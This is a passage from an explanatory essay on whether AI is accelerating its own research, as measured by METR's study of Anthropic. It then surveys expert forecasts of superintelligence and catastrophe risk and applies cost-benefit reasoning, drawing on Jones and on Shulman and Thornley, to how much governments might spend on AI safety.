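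Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up and, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, and it disclosed where they depended on hidden evidence. But it said that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so full disclosure might not settle the matter.

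### Other explanations for the faster pace

When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. The recent acceleration may just be the benefit of large-scale reasoning training, which reached Anthropic later than OpenAI.

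Epoch AI's earlier work supports the first part of this account. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past data, tested how well each predicted results it had not seen, and attributed the acceleration on three of its four measures to reasoning models. Nobody credited the 2024 speed-up to AI doing research, because AI agents were not yet good enough. If AI is now producing a second acceleration, the industry as a whole should have sped up twice, but nostalgebraist sees no sign of that in the public data.

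Mowshowitz replies, in effect, that the public data are incomplete. Someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see steady progress with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos. That view is much harder to defend once the company's unreleased models are included. The explanations also have different implications for future progress. A one-off gain from reasoning training would leave Anthropic on a steeper but steady path, while a growing contribution from AI would make the path steeper still.

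Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes METR's figures at face value and works out what they imply for researchers. She did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. Capability depends on algorithms and on the computing power used in training. If the pace doubles while computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, and she assumes 2 to 3 times. Better algorithms require labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so she estimates that labour must rise roughly 10 times.

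Anthropic's employees say internal models make them about 12 times as productive. The agreement with Cotra's figure is striking but not very strong evidence. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but people may still be poor judges of how much the tools help. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on how much labour and experiments each matter, and she says it could plausibly be much higher or lower.

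Even a tenfold gain in labour would not establish that r is high enough for an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds strong evidence in the study that more capable models supply much more research labour, but less evidence on whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that labour barely matters, but computing power could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson moderately raised his estimate of the chance of an explosion and thinks it "could still go either way". Some other forecasters revised their timelines more sharply.

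### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

One month before METR's study, Google DeepMind reported that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computing power and greater investment.

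One would expect this from Thorstad's bottlenecks. If programming takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the team works only twice as fast, or less if people must check the code. The steady index also suggests that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how close research is to being automated.

The two reports do not necessarily conflict. Anthropic's models may be better at research, or its staff may have reorganised their work around them sooner. The companies also used different indexes, and METR was an outside evaluator while Google DeepMind was assessing itself. Google DeepMind's message had become less clear by late November, when Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International. He did not give a number, so the October index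 remains the better evidence for Google DeepMind, though it may be too old to reflect a recent change.

### Superhuman AI without an explosion

The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog Noahpinion, wrote in his introduction that he did not know who was right about the explosion and doubted that it mattered much in practice. He argued that AI is already superhuman in many respects and, at its present speed, will soon be strongly superhuman in most or all of them. He expects the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" whether or not there is an explosion before then.

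In the feedback model, this could happen even if r is only 0.5, too low for an explosion, as long as companies double the number of chips that run AI researchers every year. Once growth settles down, software efficiency also doubles every year. The amount of AI research therefore quadruples annually, and with r at 0.5, those two doublings of research produce one doubling of efficiency. Chips and software together improve fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in a decade.

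Smith's forecast needs more than this, because no one knows how much intelligence a millionfold increase in effective computing power would add, and judgment may improve more slowly than other abilities. Steady progress also depends more on the supply of chips than a software explosion would. If r is 0.5 and companies stop adding computing power, efficiency gains begin to shrink within a few years, as in the slow half of the table. How far AI advances would then depend on electricity and money, and someone who rejects the software explosion still has to ask whether these will last long enough.

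## How likely do forecasters think superintelligence is?

By late 2026, a number of forecasters no longer thought superintelligence was unlikely, though people who argue for preparing often call it unlikely but important. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published on the news site Defense One on 19 November, that experts think it may arrive as soon as 2027. But "may" could mean 2% or 60%, and forecasters who give numbers are often estimating different events.

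### Arrival, date and catastrophe

The S-curve argument is about whether AI becomes superintelligent before its progress levels off, however long that takes. Forecasters more often estimate the chance that it happens by a given date, which can be low even if AI progress eventually levels off at a very high level, because progress may be slow. Many people who want to prepare mainly worry about a catastrophe, such as AI killing much of humanity or taking control from it, but superintelligence could arrive without causing one.

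Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives before a plateau, a 75% chance that it comes by 2040 if it comes at all, and a 10% chance that it then causes a catastrophe:

0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 (arrival by 2040)

0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 (arrival by 2040, followed by a catastrophe)

This person thinks that superintelligence will probably arrive by 2040 and that it will probably not be a disaster. Someone else might give it only a 10% chance of arriving by 2040 but a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Both would put the overall risk at 6%, even though they disagree about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be.

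Even forecasts that give a date can refer to different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that people mean when they discuss AI "timelines", including the creation of a system with certain abilities, its first effects on the physical world, and the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These events could be years apart.

### Forecasts for the next few years

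The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, made one of the largest recent forecast revisions. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, the group wrote that its forecasts had hardly changed and that it felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, it revised them in response to METR's study of Anthropic.

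In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming companies do not deliberately slow down much. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. This is narrower than superintelligence. The closest milestone in their forecast is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which they give a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

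Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which mostly pointed to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group's own model had also just failed badly. Under even its most aggressive version, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, the speedup the group derives from METR's report, was less than 4%. A surprise that large is a reason to doubt both the model and the measurement. The group looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

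Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover during that year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His reasons included METR's findings and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

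Christiano's two numbers rest on different assumptions. The 10% allows for the chance that companies slow down, and he thinks the risk is significantly higher if they go ahead at full speed. Dividing 10% by one third therefore gives a lower limit, so if only a superintelligence could take over, he must think that one built at full speed within the year would have more than a 30% chance of doing so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can.

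Other close observers made smaller revisions. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) also includes a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Erdil, who is more sceptical, put it at around 20%, which is not a remote chance for an event within about two years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but the two agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different.

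### What larger panels expect

The people above follow AI for a living, and several became known for taking rapid progress seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a broader panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting world events.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). To qualify, an AI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median expert expects it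 in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes as likely as not in the late 2050s.

The median expert's 80% chance of AGI by 2100 leaves at most a 20% chance that AI levels off permanently below AGI. The median expert could still think a plateau below superintelligence is more likely than that, because superintelligence is a higher standard.

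This panel's forecast is far lower than the AI Futures Project's. The panel gives AI about a 20% chance of meeting a lower standard by 2039, while the AI Futures Project gives it a 35% to 65% chance of meeting a higher one before 2028. Part of the difference is timing, since the panel answered six months before METR's study and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The panel also had to allow for regulation, wars and deliberate slowdowns. But these factors can't explain most of the gap, and the two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve.

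The wording of the question can shift such forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI scientists, those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median of 2047, while those asked when every occupation could be fully automated gave 2116. This gap is surprising because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

The 2047 figure was 14 years earlier than the 2061 figure from a similar survey reported in 2018. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open whether the experts had learned something or were following an old habit of predicting AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. The 2047 figure was within that range in 2023, at 24 years away, as was the panel's 2050 figure in 2026.

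| Forecaster | Date | Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | No large deliberate slowdown | 35–65% |
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | No slowdown | About 33% |
| Erdil, interviewed by Patel | Nov 2026 | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | None given | About 20% |
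| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists before 2100 | None | 80% |
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | Nov 2026 | AI takeover within a year | None | About 10% |

### How likely is a catastrophe?

The same panel separately estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gives a 2% chance if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by then.

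So even if something close to superintelligence arrives within a few years, the median expert thinks a catastrophe on this scale will probably not follow. But that threshold is very high. The same experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050.

Forecasters agree much less about catastrophe than about dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger discussed their differences. The worried group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

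The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years, is far more pessimistic than either group. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They also quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who suggested 10% over 20 years as a reasonable number to give governments but has said that he actually thinks the risk is above 50%.

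### Narayanan's human bottlenecks

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects people to remain a bottleneck however capable AI becomes. He and Sayash Kapoor argued this in detail in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting organisations to adopt them are separate steps, and the later ones depend on how fast people and institutions can change. For example, factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work around electric motors.

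This is a strong argument about when AI will transform the economy. It is less relevant to when superintelligence will exist, since a company could have such a system in its data centre while hospitals and courts carried on much as before. People would delay its arrival only if they were the bottleneck in AI research, for instance because they still had to choose the experiments and check the results. Google DeepMind's October report and METR's study of Anthropic support different conclusions about whether they are.

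Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction. They doubted that AI would do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of what makes these hard to predict is chance. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November 2026, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. That is faster progress than many people expected, but it doesn't refute the prediction. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI forecasting should level off at about this point. If AI forecasters pull well ahead of humans in the next few years, forecasting will be another field in which AI progress didn't stop at human level.

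### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Three years later, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. One such miss proves little, because even a careful forecaster should occasionally see a 2.3% event happen. But across this question and three about AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave what actually happened an average probability of only 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%.

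These four misses probably happened mainly because language models improved faster than the forecasters expected, so they count for less than four independent errors. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Over all 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

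Later panels were also too cautious. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so luck may have played a part. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) forecast a 60% chance that AI would help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved about a year later.

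The panel's forecasts of time horizons became outdated even faster. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that the leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done well. Todd also underestimated progress. In March 2025 he projected a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

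Forecasters have also overestimated progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the AI Futures Project's own scenario, an estimate the project later raised to about 75%. Forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* treats that as a small miss, because the models Epoch had tested could together solve 87% of the problems.

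Forecasters can overcorrect for past errors. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra abandoned her 24-hour forecast for time horizons and guessed on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November figure was measured on different tasks, but it was well inside her original range of 15 to 40 hours. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026.

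Older forecasts of human-level AI were often far too optimistic. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) includes a 1965 forecast by I. J. Good, the mathematician who first described an intelligence explosion. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century. The archive collects failed predictions, so it isn't a representative sample, but it shows that experts can be too early by decades.

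### Judging forecasts of an event with no precedent

Most forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress, but this does not necessarily mean that superintelligence is closer than they think. Most of the questions scored so far concern mathematics, programming and other work with checkable answers, where AI has improved fastest. A forecaster could badly underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and still be right that AI will take decades to develop research judgment. However, forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue, which depends on what customers will pay for rather than on checkable answers. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they passed that figure in July.

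We cannot tell whose long-term forecasts are best from their short-term accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of experts, concludes that none of the groups' forecasts seems especially reliable and that together they neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

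Forecasters also tend to revise their dates in the same direction at the same time. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), most people whose forecasts it tracks moved towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, later ones in 2025, and earlier ones again in 2026. Some of this must be a reasonable response to shared news. But people who read the same posts and react to the same METR study do not form their views independently, so ten similar forecasts deserve much less weight than ten separate investigations would.

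Waiting a few more years may not settle much. If someone gives equal credence to Christiano's forecast of one in three and a sceptic's forecast of 2%, superintelligence arriving within the year would count strongly against the sceptic, because Christiano considered that outcome about 17 times as likely. If it doesn't arrive, the sceptic's share of the credence should rise only from 50% to about 60%, because the sceptic gave that outcome a 98% probability and Christiano gave it 67%. And if companies slow down, as Christiano wants them to, the outcome won't test his forecast, because he made it on the condition that they don't.

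## Why prepare for something unlikely?

Most homeowners never have a serious fire and don't expect one, but they still buy smoke alarms and insurance. The argument for preparing for superintelligence works the same way. Forecasters don't have to agree on the probability, as long as it is high enough to justify preparing.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a house worth $400,000 has a 3% chance of burning down in the next 30 years. A sprinkler system would halve the damage, so on average it saves 3% × ½ × $400,000, or $6,000, and the owner should install it if it costs less than that. In general, preparing is worthwhile when:

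p × f × L > c

Here p is the probability of the event, L is the loss it would cause, f is the fraction of the loss that preparation averts, and c is the cost of preparing. The left side is the expected value of the preparation. Dividing both sides by f × L gives the break-even probability, above which preparing is worth the cost:

break-even probability = c / (f × L)

If the sprinklers cost $4,000, the break-even probability is 2%. The owner can then buy them without knowing whether the true risk is 3% or 6%.

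Buying insurance usually fails this test. Insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, so the average customer loses money. Insurance is still sensible because losing a house would ruin most people, while paying the premium would not. For a loss that large, it can be reasonable to spend more than the formula would justify. But preparing for the worst AI catastrophes is more like installing sprinklers than buying insurance, because insurers only compensate people after a loss, and there might be nobody left to compensate.

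Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. If it has a 1% chance of happening and a programme would avert a tenth of the loss, the programme is worth up to $100 billion. That value depends as much on the share of the loss averted as on the probability of the catastrophe.

| Fraction of the loss averted | Most worth spending at a 1% risk | Break-even probability of a $100 billion programme |
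|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 billion | 0.2% |
| 10% | $100 billion | 1% |
| 1% | $10 billion | 10% |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | 100% |

In the last row, the programme breaks even only if the catastrophe is certain. Preparation that does nothing can't be justified, no matter how likely the catastrophe or how large the loss. The fraction f should include only what the programme adds. If AI companies would have fixed half of the problem anyway to protect their business, a government that pays for those same fixes has averted nothing.

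A programme can also pass the test as a whole while wasting most of its money. Suppose the first $20 billion averts 8% of the loss and the other $80 billion averts only 2% more. At a 1% risk, the first part is worth $80 billion and the second $20 billion. The total benefit equals the $100 billion cost, but a sensible government would spend only the first $20 billion.

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe, not of superintelligence. Someone who is 90% sure that AI will level off first, and sees a 10% chance of catastrophe if it doesn't, should put p at 1%. With the same 10% chance, someone who is 99% sure of a plateau should put p at 0.1%. In the $100 trillion example, that still justifies spending $10 billion if doing so would avert a tenth of the loss. Someone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive therefore has reason to support a smaller programme, but would need a further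 argument for having no programme at all.

### Asteroids, floods and pandemics

Governments already spend money preparing for unlikely disasters. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024 and estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough at the upper end to destroy a city. Its chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 soon reached 1%. Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses* reports that 1% is the threshold for an official response, so an international network issued a global alert and space agencies began to discuss ways of stopping the asteroid.

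According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the estimated chance of the asteroid hitting Earth peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025, the highest the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. New observations lowered the estimate to 1.5% the next day, then to 0.28%, and finally to 0.004%.

ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that this rise and fall was normal. Suppose astronomers begin with 1,000 equally likely paths, 10 of which hit Earth, for a 1% chance of impact. If better measurements rule out 700 of the paths that miss, the chance rises to 10 in 300, or 3.3%. The next measurements will probably rule out the remaining 10, and the chance will drop to zero. About 97 out of 100 alarms at the 3% level should end this way, so a false alarm doesn't show that the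 response was a mistake.

The response was also inexpensive. Astronomers used existing telescopes, and engineers checked whether any spacecraft already in flight could reach the asteroid and found that none could. Nobody built a new mission for a 3% risk that might disappear within days.

Other parts of asteroid defence cost more. Axios' *Who's really spending longtermist billions* (2022) puts the cost of DART, a test in which NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid's small moon to change its orbit, at $324.5 million. NASA's planetary defence budget was then $142.7 million a year, $55 million more than the agency had requested. NASA is also building NEO Surveyor, a $1.6 billion space telescope to find dangerous asteroids.

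Governments have only partly acted on this reasoning, though. Congress set NASA the goal of finding 90% of nearby asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. By April 2025, NASA had found about 45%, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). In May 2025, the responsible office still had only one full-time civil servant overseeing the work.

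The Netherlands has gone much further to protect itself against floods. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people there, a government commission recommended that the sea defences of central Holland withstand a storm surge expected only once in 10,000 years. Someone who lives there for 80 years has less than a 1% chance of seeing one. The mathematician David van Dantzig helped the commission compare the cost of higher dikes with the flood damage they would prevent, the same comparison as in the formula.

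In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this reasoning to pandemics. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, a risk of roughly 1% a year. If better preparation prevented one in five, that preparation would be worth $32 billion a year (1% × 0.2 × $16 trillion).

Shulman and Thornley propose measures that include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network that checks wastewater for new diseases. They estimate that these would cost about $30 billion a year, and that the benefits would narrowly exceed the cost if the measures prevented one pandemic in five. They expect the measures to prevent a larger share than that, and the calculation leaves out pandemics worse than Covid. It also relies on the observed frequency of past pandemics, and there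 is no observed frequency for an AI catastrophe.

### How much is it worth spending on AI?

The most detailed economic estimate for AI comes from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on preventing one death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. By that standard, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person of about $85,000.

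That figure is what removing the whole risk would be worth, so the next step is to ask how much of it money can remove. In Jones's model, a society can spend some of its income on safety for several years, after which AI either causes extinction or doesn't. The risk depends on spending x:

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how quickly spending works. Each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before. Society should keep spending until another dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety, because a programme can be worth its total cost even when part of the spending is wasteful.

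In the baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk arriving in ten years, half of which is removable. He also assumes that spending the country's entire output for one year would eliminate only half of the removable part. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Baseline | Lower value and best spending | Higher value and best spending |
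|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without any spending | 1% | 0.5%: 8.3% of GDP | 2%: 23.2% of GDP |
| Share of the risk that is removable | 50% | 20%: 5.9% | 80%: 20.8% |
| Share of removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 20%: 7.2% | 80%: 12.5% |
| Value of preventing one death | $10 million | $5 million: 8.3% | $15 million: 20.2% |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5: 16.9% | 20: 10.2% |

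The values in the third row are lower on both sides of the baseline. When spending has little effect, spending more isn't worthwhile, and when it is very effective, a smaller budget is enough.

These results all exclude people not yet born. Including one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline to 29.5%.

When the risk is low enough, the best budget in the model is zero. Solving Jones's equations with his other baseline inputs puts this threshold at a risk of about 0.24% for the decade, or roughly one in 420. The threshold is higher if preparation is less effective. For example, if only a tenth of the risk were removable, a 1% risk would not justify any spending.

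Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could eliminate ranged from 0% to 100%, and the time available ranged from 5 to 20 years. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs. In 33% it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 13%.

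Those percentages reflect the ranges Jones chose, so they don't mean there is a two-in-three chance that large spending is right. Drawing the risk evenly from 0% to 2%, for example, assumes an average risk of 1%. The 8.1% average isn't quite a recommendation either, because a government has to choose one budget without knowing which of the 10 million cases it is in, and the best single budget may differ from the average of the best budgets for each case.

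Another problem is that economists infer the value of a life from small risks to individuals, such as the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. Jones has to assume that the loss of everyone is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Many people would consider extinction worse than that, which would make his figures too low. On the other hand, voters might be willing to pay far less than their choices about dangerous jobs imply.

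Jones compares his results with Covid, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. This shows that a rich country will bear such a cost, but he acknowledges that it doesn't show 4% was the right amount. The cost was also easier to accept because people could see the disease spreading and protect themselves by staying at home.

The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces the risk, let alone several hundred billion. If a budget of that size arrived suddenly, there might be far too few qualified researchers and good projects to use it. The model includes diminishing returns, but their strength is an assumption.

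Jones still favours spending far more than today, at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026). "You don't have to believe the probability is 90%," he says, because even a 1% risk justifies economically large measures. In his model, this holds if money can remove a reasonable share of the risk. His worst cases also include people using AI to make a deadly virus. That might not require superintelligence, so his 1% would not necessarily fall to zero if AI progress levelled off early.

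### Do future generations have to count?

Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, often argue for preventing catastrophes by pointing to the enormous number of people who might one day live. Shulman and Thornley think governments should not rely on this argument, because many voters reject its premise and those who accept it could end up demanding extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in the risk of extinction. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on prevention than governments do now.

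One analysis covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Based on estimates by Toby Ord, it puts the risk over the next century at 5% for nuclear war, 3% for pandemics and 10% for AI. The combined risk is about 17% for the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

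Their proposed measures would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and they assume that these would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in three steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points, because a catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
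2. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, a high rate for government analysis, reduces this to $646 billion.

Even with these cautious values, the benefit exceeds the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider a higher value of life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With those values, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

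The result depends on the size of the risk reduction, which is a judgment, not a measurement. To make 0.1 percentage points seem plausible, Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge number of possible worlds, all consistent with what we know about ours, and suggest that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Under their other cautious assumptions, a $400 billion package breaks even at about 0.06 percentage points, so its benefits would fall short of its cost if they had overestimated its effect by a factor of two.

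The package's listed costs add up to about $320 billion, most of it for biological threats. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion, or about 3%, although AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk. So even if the package as a whole is worth its cost, the AI part may not be. But at the same value per point of risk, the $10 billion would be worth spending if it prevented a catastrophe in only about one of every 65,000 possible worlds.

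Jones's minimum of $310 billion a year is about 300 times the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley allow for AI. Shulman and Thornley priced particular things that a government could buy, while Jones calculated what safety would be worth if money could keep buying it. His figure can justify looking for more ways to spend money well, but a government would still have to find them before spending that much.

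Cost-benefit analysis can undervalue some measures. It gives little support to refuges where a few people could survive and rebuild civilisation, because these would do almost nothing for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund refuges only to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future. The analysis also undervalues protection shared between countries if each country counts only its own citizens. On their cautious figures, a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the bill.

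### The price of waiting

A government could accept all of this and still prefer to wait until the danger is clearer. Waiting is often sensible, since most alarms turn out to be false. With the asteroid 2024 YR4, astronomers needed only a few more nights of observation to rule out an impact.

They were lucky with the timing, because the asteroid was moving away and would have been out of every telescope's view by mid-April 2025, until it returned in 2028. If the risk had still been significant in April, nobody could have reduced the uncertainty from Earth for about three years. Scientific American reports that in simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one spacecraft like DART could reliably deflect a 90-metre asteroid, but the small change in its path would need ten years to build up. Fewer than eight years remained before the possible impact. Kathryn Kumamoto, who heads the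 laboratory's planetary defence programme, said "we couldn't afford to" wait until 2028.

In August 2025, astronomers had not yet ruled out that the same asteroid would hit the Moon, and engineers faced a similar deadline. Barbee (2025) found that the best scouting missions would have to launch in late 2028, leaving about three years to build them. Delay had already made deflecting the asteroid look impractical, but missions launched between late 2029 and early 2032 could still break it up.

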